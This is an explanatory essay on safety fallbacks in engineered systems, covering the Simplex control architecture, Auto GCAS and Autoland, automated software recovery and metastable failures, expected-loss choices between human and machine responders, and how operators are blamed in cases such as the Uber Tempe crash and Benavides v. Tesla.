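Redundant computers help little when all of them run the same faulty program. Some engineers therefore have separate teams write different programs for the same job, then choose a result by vote among the programs' outputs. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) questions whether such diversity makes software more robust, and proposes what engineers now call the Simplex architecture. The idea grew out of work on control software at Carnegie Mellon University, including *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi,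 1995).

Lecture slides based on *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Sha of the University of Illinois, describe a system with three parts. A complex controller does the work and performs well but may contain bugs. A simple controller performs less well but is highly reliable because engineers can check it thoroughly. A monitor switches control between them.

For a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole, engineers first work out the simple controller's *recovery region*, which is every combination of position, speed, tilt and rate of fall from which it can bring the pole upright without running off the track. They often summarise these quantities in a single number *V*, which behaves a little like energy in that it always falls while the simple controller is running. They then find a limit *c* such that the simple controller can recover from any state where *V* is at most *c*.

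The complex controller can now move the cart in any way that keeps the system within that region. Perhaps 50 times a second, the monitor measures the cart and the pole and calculates the worst state that the complex controller could produce before the next check. If *V* might exceed *c* by then, the monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the pole from falling. The monitor can do this without finding the bug, and engineers can repair or replace the complex controller afterwards.

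Sha (2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A new, fast program sorts a list, and the system checks the result. If the result is wrong, the system uses bubble sort, a slow method that engineers have proved correct. For a million items, bubble sort needs roughly 500 billion comparisons, while a fast method needs about 20 million. The user may have to wait a long time, but will get a correctly sorted list however bad the new program is. The arrangement works well because checking a list takes only a million comparisons, far fewer than sorting it.

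A small calculation shows why a simple backup can be a better use of effort than several complex programs. It assumes that a program's chance of working is *e*<sup>−*C*/*E*</sup>, where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort spent on checking it. Each complex program has *C* = 1, the simple one has *C* = 0.1, and there are 10 units of effort to spend. The values are illustrative, and the calculation also assumes that programs fail independently and that switching or voting works perfectly.

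| How the effort is spent | Chance of a safe result |
|---|---|
| All 10 units on one complex program | 90% |
| 3.3 units on each of three complex programs, which vote | 83% |
| 7 units on a complex program and 3 on a simple backup | 99.6% |

Voting does worse than a single program here because each version gets only a third of the effort. With the simple backup, the complex program works 87% of the time, and the backup handles nearly all the rest at lower performance.

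The architecture works only if the monitor measures the system's state correctly, checks it often enough, and keeps running if the complex controller crashes. If the monitor and the controller rely on the same broken sensor, the monitor may not detect the problem. The architecture also needs a test for danger that is simpler than the task itself. Such a test exists for a falling pole but not for, say, a bad business decision.

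The simple backup controller must be able to recover from every state in its region. Engineers prove this using a mathematical model of the machine, so the proof may no longer apply if a wheel starts slipping or a wing loses a panel. The backup must also be able to keep the system safe until the complex controller returns or people arrive.

### When the machine is the fallback for the person

The complex part of this arrangement doesn't have to be a computer. Sha notes that his sorting system would give a correct result even if a human did the sorting. The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement in its F-16 fighters, in which the pilot flies and a computer takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

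The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, is designed to prevent crashes that typically involve an undamaged aircraft whose pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time.

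The system can wait until very late to pull up. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second with its wings level, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. Levelling out with a 5 g pull takes about 210 metres of height, so the system could start pulling when the aircraft is 1.7 seconds from the ground. A pilot who took two seconds to react from that point would crash before pulling up. A real system needs some margin, and more time if it first has to roll the aircraft.

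In 2016 Auto GCAS rolled a student pilot's aircraft upright as he came round after fainting during a high-speed turn. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the pilot's later meeting with the engineers who had tested the system. The most recent count comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company's own page gives the same totals but still describes 2019 deliveries as planned, so the count may be several years out of date.

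Investigators can count these rescues more easily than rescues by pilots, because each involves a distinct automatic manoeuvre. Some of the pilots might have pulled up in time anyway, but an unconscious one probably wouldn't have. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes. Israel is now adding it to its F-16s, and the US Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports.

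Auto GCAS also avoids much of the out-of-the-loop problem because it intervenes so rarely and so late that pilots still do the ordinary flying and keep their skills. They could become careless if they expected the system to save them, and a test pilot quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory warned them not to use it "as a crutch".

Landing takes much longer than a pull-up and involves more decisions. Garmin's Autoland, designed mainly for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, chooses an airport, flies there, lands and brakes. It made what the company calls its first emergency landing on 20 December 2025, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

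The aircraft was a Beechcraft King Air climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's account in Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft passed 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. Garmin's emergency descent mode switched on automatically, and the pilots then let Autoland continue. The aircraft landed near Denver just over half an hour after take-off.

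Some early reports, including Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, attributed the landing to a pilot's incapacitation, but the operator later said that both pilots had remained conscious and capable. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work in a real emergency, but the pilots could have corrected a mistake. US authorities were reviewing the landing, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025).

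The King Air's pilots could supervise while the machine flew, which reverses the usual handover. Similarly, a disoriented F-16 pilot can manually start an automatic recovery. She only has to realise that she is disoriented, which is much easier than working out which way is up.

### How software repairs itself

A computer service can do more to repair itself than an aircraft can, because replacing a broken program with a fresh copy takes almost no time or effort. *Automated recovery* means detecting a fault and restoring service without human help.

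Self-repair often starts with a *health check*, in which a monitoring program sends each server a small request every few seconds. If a server fails to answer several times in a row, the program stops sending it customers' work and restarts it. The restart clears the server's memory and returns the server to a known starting state. Like safe halting, restarting doesn't require diagnosing the fault.

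A restart can't help if the program itself is faulty, so engineers try to limit how many customers a new version can affect. In a *staged release*, they install it on perhaps 1% of the servers, compare the errors on those servers with errors on the rest, and gradually extend it if nothing looks wrong. If errors rise, automation performs a *rollback*, returning the servers to an earlier version believed to be sound.

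Installing a new version in stages limits the harm but slows detection. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a minute and the new version fails on one request in 1,000. Installed everywhere, it would cause 300 failures in half an hour. On 1% of the servers, it would cause about three, with a 5% chance of causing none. Engineers who waited only five minutes at that stage would have about a 61% chance of seeing no failures. If the old version also fails occasionally, they need to wait longer to notice a difference.

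### When recovery fails or makes things worse

These mechanisms cover only faults whose symptoms engineers have foreseen. A check that tests whether a server answers will miss a server that quickly returns wrong data. Rollback works only if the earlier version is safe. At Knight Capital it wasn't, and removing the new code from seven healthy servers made them faulty too. Whatever caused the failure may also disable the recovery system. In the October 2025 AWS outage, all three copies of the DNS program had the same defect, so none of them could repair the records.

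Automatic recovery can also make a failure worse. Saarland University's *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability* describes a "killer health check". A server becomes too busy to answer the check in time, so the monitoring program removes it from service and sends its work to the others. They become overloaded and fail their own checks. Removing a server would make sense if it were broken, but here the servers have too much work between them.

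*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for *metastable failures*, in which a temporary shock overloads a system and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed. The usual cause is the *retry*, when a program that gets no answer in time sends its request again. Retrying helps when one program's request went missing, but when a server is already too busy, retries from thousands of programs add to its load.

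The first four rows of this table follow an example in the *Metastable Failures in the Wild* slides (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022). Each program in the example retries once.

| What happens | Requests the service can handle per second | Requests arriving per second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 |
| Background work slows the service | 600 | 700 |
| Requests time out and programs retry | 600 | 1,400 |
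| The background work ends | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Operators turn away 300 of the 700 original requests | 1,000 | 800 |

In the fourth row, the original problem is gone, but the service is still overloaded. The queue is so long that the servers work almost entirely on requests whose senders have already given up, which makes the next requests late too. In the fifth row, operators turn away enough requests for the queue to clear. Once answers arrive on time, senders stop retrying and the operators can accept all requests again.

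Suppose that programs give up on a request after one second. In the second row, the queue grows by 100 requests a second and the slowed service handles 600 a second, so timeouts begin after about six seconds, when 600 requests are waiting. If the background work ends before then, the service recovers by itself. If it ends later, retries can keep the overload going indefinitely. Few human operators could diagnose the problem within six seconds.

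The service's normal load determines whether it can recover from overload without help. If each failed request leads to *r* retries, a load of *L* requests a second becomes (1 + *r*)*L* during the failure. The service can recover on its own only if this is less than its capacity. With one retry per failed request and a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, the normal load must stay below 500. At 700, the service works normally until a disturbance makes requests fail, and then retries raise the load to 1,400 and keep it overloaded.

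Companies run many services in this vulnerable condition because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a *cache*, which stores recent answers, deals with 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle.

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors, such as faulty releases, and older undetected bugs made up about 45% of the triggers, so staged release could have prevented some of the failures. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days. Huang and colleagues also count at least four metastable failures among 15 major AWS outages in a decade. The server-management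 backlog during the AWS outage of October 2025 looks like another, since expired leases kept adding to the work that had delayed them.

The engineers usually recovered by turning away work, although they also used restarts, extra capacity and rollbacks. One database outage had begun with engineers restarting servers one after another. Only one of the 21 entries lists automation among the remedies, and that outage lasted just over an hour. Automation may work more often than this suggests, because companies rarely publish reports about overloads that a program fixed within seconds. Huang and colleagues also had to rely on vague descriptions to judge whether some of the failures were metastable.

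In a review of Bronson and colleagues' paper, the engineer Brooker (2021) recommends it but says it overstates its novelty, since control engineers and health-care researchers have long known about similar problems. Other fields may therefore already have remedies that software engineers can borrow.

### Moving the human work to design time

All of these designs still depend on people, who do their work earlier. Someone has to calculate the recovery region, decide what a health check tests, and choose how often programs retry. Bainbridge similarly objected that designers are human too, and that their mistakes can cause serious trouble once a plant is running. A designer's mistake can also have wider effects than an operator's, because every copy of the system contains it.

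But designers can take months rather than ten seconds to find the answer, ask colleagues to look for errors, and test the result before anyone's life depends on it. Auto GCAS, for example, was required to activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground, according to Air Combat Command, which operates most of the US Air Force's fighters. Engineers had years to check this, as flight tests began in 2009 and the system entered service in late 2014, according to Lockheed Martin. Repeating a test also reveals more about software than about a pilot, who is no longer surprised the second time.

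Engineers are beginning to analyse metastable failures in the same way. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simpler model for predicting whether a system can get stuck. These methods are new, and Isaacs and colleagues demonstrate theirs on a deliberately simple service. Large companies run many services that depend on one another, and an analysis can easily leave out an important connection.

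The analysis also goes out of date when somebody changes the system. In the retry example, an engineer might raise the number of retries from one to three, hoping to make the service more reliable. That would lower the safe load from 500 requests a second to 250, but nobody would notice on an ordinary day.

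## How can a designer choose between the person and the machine?

Engineers who plan a fallback have to decide whether the person or the machine responds when an alarm sounds. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing the one with the lower *expected loss*. To calculate it for each, the designer multiplies the probability of every kind of mistake by the loss it would cause and adds the results.

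In its simplest form, the expected loss per alarm is

(1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a needless halt) + *p* × *m* × (cost of an unstopped failure)

Here *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *f* is the share of false alarms on which the candidate halts the system, and *m* is the share of real failures that the candidate doesn't stop in time. Sheridan and Parasuraman also include the benefits of correct decisions, which this version sets to zero.

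### A worked comparison

Suppose 20% of alarms are real, a needless halt does 1 unit of harm, and an unstopped failure does 100. The machine halts on every alarm and stops 95% of real failures. The person checks first, so she halts on only 10% of false alarms, but she is late or wrong on 30% of real ones.

| Who responds | Loss from needless halts | Loss from unstopped failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
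| Machine | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Person who misses 30% of real failures | 0.08 | 6.00 | 6.08 |
| Person who misses 2% of real failures | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The machine uses no judgement, and four out of five of its halts are needless, but it still does much better than the person who misses 30%. Her judgement reduces the loss from needless halts by 0.72 per alarm, but her misses add 5.

If she missed only 2%, she would do better than the machine. Her loss is 0.08 + 20*m*, where *m* is her miss rate, and it equals the machine's loss of 1.80 when *m* is 8.6%. Above that rate, the machine is the better choice.

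Her misses include late responses and wrong decisions. If she always decided correctly and her takeover times followed the earlier lognormal example, with a median of 3 seconds, she would need a time budget of about 5.9 seconds to match the machine. If she instead misjudged 5% of real alarms, she would need about 7.3 seconds.

People sometimes do worse than a miss rate of 30%. In *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), de Waard and Brookhuis describe a simulator experiment in which an automated car failed to react to a vehicle merging just in front of it. Half of the drivers did nothing, and another 14% responded very late. No warning sounded, though, so people responding to an alarm should do better.

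The choice also depends on how often alarms are real. The person who misses 30% does better than the machine if fewer than about 3.5% of alarms are real, which can easily happen when failures are rare. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of failures and gives a false alarm on one check in 1,000. If failures occur on one check in 10,000, about 9% of alarms are real and the machine is the better choice. If failures are ten times rarer, only about 1% of alarms are real and the person is better.

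### Rejected take-offs

The time available can change within a single task. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, analysed what should happen when an airliner's engine fails during the take-off run. If the engine fails below a decision speed called V1, the pilots should brake. At V1 or above, they should take off and then make an emergency landing, because they may no longer have enough runway to stop.

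Inagaki (2003) notes in *Adaptive Automation* that pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise an alert during the takeoff run, analyse the situation, decide and start to brake. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 72 metres each second. The correct response to an "engine failure" alert also changes at V1, the decision speed, from stopping the takeoff to continuing it.

In Inagaki's model, the pilot may believe a false alert, dismiss a real one or be unable to decide, and wrong or late decisions cause losses that vary with the situation. He calculated the expected loss after an alert for different ways of assigning authority. The pilot should decide when the speed is far below V1, because she has time to use her judgement. The computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concluded that designers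 should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

The accident record gives this some support. A review reported by AINonline (2015) covered about 430 million take-offs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots rejected 143,000 of them, and 97 of those rejections ended in fatal accidents or serious damage. Statistics cited by Inagaki in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection show that 58% of overruns after a rejected take-off followed a decision to stop made above V1.

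But only 21% of the 97 serious cases involved engine failure, so a computer that monitored only the engines would have been relevant to about 20 of them. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* describes pilots also stopping for burst tyres and other problems, often when continuing would be safer. A computer could prevent many of these errors by blocking every stop above V1, whatever the problem. It wouldn't need to diagnose the problem, but blocking the stop would be disastrous on the rare occasion when the aircraft couldn't fly.

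A better display might make it unnecessary to take authority away from the pilot. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) found that a "Go" or "Abort" message worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution, which leaves the pilot to work out what to do. However, Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. An "Abort" message can also become wrong within a second, as the aircraft passes V1.

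### Halt first, then let a person decide

A designer can also divide the job. The machine halts on every alarm, and a person then investigates and decides whether to restart.

In the worked example, suppose that a needless halt counts as a loss of 0.2 instead of 1 if someone ends it promptly. Suppose also that the person wrongly restarts the system after 1% of the real failures that the machine has stopped, and that the harm then happens. The loss per alarm is 0.16 from brief needless halts, 1.00 from failures the machine doesn't stop, and 0.19 from wrong restarts. The total is 1.35, which is less than the 1.80 for the machine alone and far less than the 6.08 for the person who has to respond at once.

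More generally, if a brief halt costs *s* and the person wrongly restarts after a share *r* of the stopped failures, the expected loss is

0.8*s* + 1 + 19*r*

The mixed policy's loss is lower than the machine's when *r* is below about 4.2% × (1 − *s*), or 3.4% if *s* is 0.2. With *s* at 0.2 and *r* at 1%, the mixed policy also does better than the person alone if she misses more than about 6% of real failures when she responds at once. It therefore beats both when people judge badly in a hurry but well with time, and when waiting for their judgement adds little loss. It doesn't beat the person who misses only 2%, because the machine fails to stop 5% of failures. If a person could stop half of those by hand, the loss would fall to 0.85.

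People's judgement could plausibly improve this much with time, if Swain and Guttmann's estimates for control-room crews are roughly right.

The advantage disappears if a brief halt does as much harm as a long one. A pilot who has braked near V1 can't then take off on the remaining runway. Waiting can also become harmful when many halted machines need the same few people, as in the Waymo blackout.

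The person deciding on a restart may also be under pressure to get the system running again. If she wrongly restarted after 5% of real failures, the expected loss would be 2.11, and the company would do better to leave the system halted until a routine inspection. Some people may also intervene more than necessary simply to feel useful. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with far more capable automation felt that they contributed too little.

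The closest support for the policy comes from research on cars. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warning a driver with braking for her. A warning prevents a crash only if the computer detects both the danger and her failure to brake, and she then responds. Automatic braking doesn't depend on her response, so it prevents at least as many crashes. But if the computer detects a danger that isn't there, a warning only annoys her, while sudden braking may cause the car behind to hit her.

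In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change, although it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the machine act first and then letting the driver take authority back, for instance by stiffening the steering wheel but allowing her to overpower it. This resembles the halt-first policy, but the car is still moving, so the driver doesn't gain time to think.

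### When nobody knows the probabilities

Designers often lack the numbers that this method needs. Inagaki recounts that Sheridan himself later discussed a well-known list of what people and machines each do better, and wrote that the data needed to use it are "mostly unavailable".

Rough numbers are often enough, though. Suppose the designer of the system in the worked example knows only that between 5% and 50% of alarms are real. The miss rate above which the machine does better than the person then lies somewhere between 6% and 22%. The machine is therefore the better choice if the person misses 30%, and the person is the better choice if they miss 2%. The designer needs more precise data only if the person's miss rate falls within that 6% to 22% range.

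This works less well for unforeseen failures. Engineers would probably measure the machine's 95% success rate by testing it on failures they had thought of. If it stopped only 60% of unforeseen failures, its expected loss would be 8.8, and even the person who misses 30% would do better. But her miss rate might also be higher for unforeseen failures, and nobody can measure either rate in advance. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) gives unforeseen events as a reason to keep people in such systems, as Rasmussen does. A designer can reasonably act on that reason without knowing the rates, but it justifies giving people a role only where they would have time to use their judgement.

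The calculation also assumes that an alarm has sounded. Tan et al. describe automation that gradually becomes less reliable without any signal, so operators have to infer the problem from scattered errors. A designer can't learn who would notice such a decline by comparing responses to alarms.

Even with perfect data, a designer may not want to minimise the average loss. Someone concerned mainly with disasters would count only unstopped failures. By that measure, the machine alone does slightly better than the halt-first policy, with 1 unstopped failure per 100 alarms against about 1.2, because each restart is another chance for a mistake. The best policy also depended on the goal in a simulation Inagaki describes, of an emergency procedure for a leaking tube in a nuclear plant. The expected completion time was shortest when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it within a set time,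 but the operator's mental workload was lowest when the computer acted and then told her.

### When people react to the machine

The simple comparison assumes that introducing the machine doesn't change how people behave. But people who experience four needless halts for every useful one may disconnect the machine. If they disconnected it a tenth of the time and nobody responded to alarms in its place, the expected loss would double, from 1.8 to 3.6.

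Frequent false alarms also lead people to start ignoring alarms, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes as the "cry-wolf effect". The paper cites evidence that an alarm may help a person only if its false-alarm rate is fairly low. A low rate is hard to achieve when hazards are rare, because designers who want to miss few of them have to accept many false alarms.

The designer can include these reactions in the calculation and adjust the alarm. Engineers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best results for the machine alone. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that this threshold is not the best one when a person checks the alarms. The halt-first policy may also help, since people have less reason to disconnect a machine if its needless halts are short.

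People may also rely on the machine too much. Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if cars performed every safety action for them, according to Inagaki's *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011). Carmakers therefore designed automatic emergency braking to reduce collision damage rather than prevent collisions. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way, because doing so would free them for only a few seconds and leave no time to intervene if the system failed. This is a good reason to think drivers won't deliberately rely on the brakes, but their attention can also drift without such a decision.

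### Decisions reserved for people

Some people hold that a human should have final authority whatever the result of the calculation. This is a central principle of *human-centred automation*, a school of design that began largely in aviation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires that a driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control".

One practical reason for the principle is that computers fail too, and if they can take control by themselves, people may have to watch them constantly. The expected-value method can account for this by including the machine's errors and the extra work they cause. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, did a probabilistic analysis that allowed for operators distrusting warnings and misunderstanding the situation, and concluded that always requiring human control is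 unwise. He also cites the engineer William Rouse's observation that people who most need a machine's help are often too busy to ask for it.

The other reason is moral. Many people think a human should make any decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The naval combat system Aegis has a mode in which an operator must press the fire button but everything else is automatic. Inagaki explains that it also has a fully automatic mode because a ship under attack may not have time to wait for the operator.

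A designer who accepts the moral objection can treat it as a constraint, choose the best policy that satisfies it, and calculate how much loss the constraint adds. In the worked example, requiring the person who misses 30% instead of the machine adds a loss of 4.28 per alarm. The added loss would be much smaller if the constraint applied only to restarting, because the machine could still halt the system at once.

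## Who is blamed when a human backup could not have helped?

When an automated system harms someone while a human operator is supervising it, people usually ask first why the operator didn't step in. The operator may have been careless, or may have had too little time or information for anyone to have done better. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who worked at the research institute Data & Society, argues that the operator tends to take the blame in either case.

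### Elish's argument

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes human operators taking the moral and legal blame when automated systems fail, which protects the technology's reputation. The term reverses the purpose of a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her first case is Three Mile Island. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that the automation had started. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they were relying on an indirect reading that was misleading. Managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved money. Designers, managers and regulators all had some control over what happened. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error", meaning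 the operators. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Her other main case is Air France 447, where news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned much lower down that Airbus already knew about the icing of the speed probes. Aviation rules encourage blaming the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot still counts as having worked, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

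Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Many lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline blamed the overdoses on a "Computer Mistake". The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the facts came out only after months of inquiry. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk just after a dramatic and highly publicised accident, when reporters need an explanation before investigators have one.

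People who use the phrase "moral crumple zone" often conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is the descriptive claim that operators are blamed out of proportion to their control. Elish's cases support this, but she chose them as illustrations and doesn't estimate how common the pattern is.

There is weaker support for the causal claim that blaming the operator protects the technology. Elish shows that coverage focused on operators, but it's hard to know how the technology would have fared otherwise, and Three Mile Island still damaged the American nuclear industry's reputation.

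Elish doesn't make the most serious claim, that companies install human backups *in order to* have someone to blame. She writes that the operator may come to bear the brunt "accidentally or intentionally". An earlier abstract, in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, described a component "intended to bear the brunt", but the published paper drops "intended". Her nearest thing to evidence is a 2015 Tesla proposal that a self-driving car change lanes only after the driver had approved it with the turn signal. That would make the driver answerable for the lane change, but it would also make the driver look first, so the proposal doesn't settle what Tesla intended.

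### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish opens her paper with a crash that was still under investigation when she wrote about it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The sequence comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

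| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About −6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| −5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| −5.2 to −2.6 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch it discards its record of her movement. |
| −3.9 | The car leaves a bend. An attentive driver would now have Herzberg in view. |
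| −1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second. |
| About −1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| −0.2 | The suppression ends, and an alarm sounds for the first time. |
| −0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |
| 0.7 | Vasquez brakes. |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take control, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. By the NTSB's figures, a driver had to start braking about two seconds before the impact to be sure of stopping. So the car relied on Vasquez to handle an emergency that it recognised too late for her to brake in time, and it warned her only a fifth of a second before impact.

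An automatic system could have used that time better. By a rough calculation, the car was 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the danger, and full braking would have stopped it in about 21. But Uber had capped automatic braking below full force and did not let the software brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

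Despite all this, the NTSB concluded that Vasquez probably could have helped. If she had been watching the road, she would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. That is a short time, but it might have been enough for an alert supervisor, since the test drivers in Liang and colleagues' review averaged 1.14 seconds. Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another.

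The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, then cut the crew to one to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in the year before the crash. Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB itself wrote in its report that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

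Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was bound to happen with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

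The descriptive claim fits the criminal case well. Only the person in the driver's seat was convicted, although others had decided on the braking rules, the crew size and the lack of supervision. Elish notes that within days the Tempe police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. But Vasquez was not powerless, and her conduct would look bad in any account of the crash.

The causal claim, that the operator acts as a crumple zone and protects the company, is weaker. Blaming Vasquez did little to protect Uber, which stopped testing everywhere for nine months, pulled its cars out of Arizona, and sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020. On intent, the NTSB's account suggests that Uber was trying to avoid false alarms and get more cars on the road, not to set up operators to take the blame. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which a company looking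 for scapegoats would have had no reason to do.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe (Insurance Journal, 2026; Quimbee, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*). Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

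Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was the fallback at all times. He admitted he was wrong to let the phone distract him, and he settled separately with the victims. Tesla argued that the technology had nothing to do with the crash because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that the name misled people (Fortune, 2025).

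In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists what Tesla was ordered to pay: $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensation. With the punitive damages included, Tesla's share was nearly three quarters of the total damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

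Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Its brief supporting Tesla, filed on 9 July, objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that other carmakers don't use. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) summarises a brief that Washington Legal Foundation filed the same day. The foundation argues that because the jury found the driver primarily responsible, there is no legal basis for punishing Tesla with $200 million.

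That is close to what Elish describes, with the operator's fault serving as a shield for the manufacturer. It isn't a very good argument as it stands. Punitive damages are a response to a defendant's own conduct, and a company can behave recklessly even when someone else behaved worse. (The brief has a separate argument that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which would matter a great deal if the court accepts it.)

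The verdict doesn't fit the theory well. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, and the jury blamed both him for failing to do so and Tesla for making that failure more likely. This is roughly what Elish would want a court to do. But it is only one verdict. Californian juries found for Tesla in two earlier trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, and prosecutors there had already charged another Autopilot driver with manslaughter over a crash that killed two people.

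### Whom do people blame?

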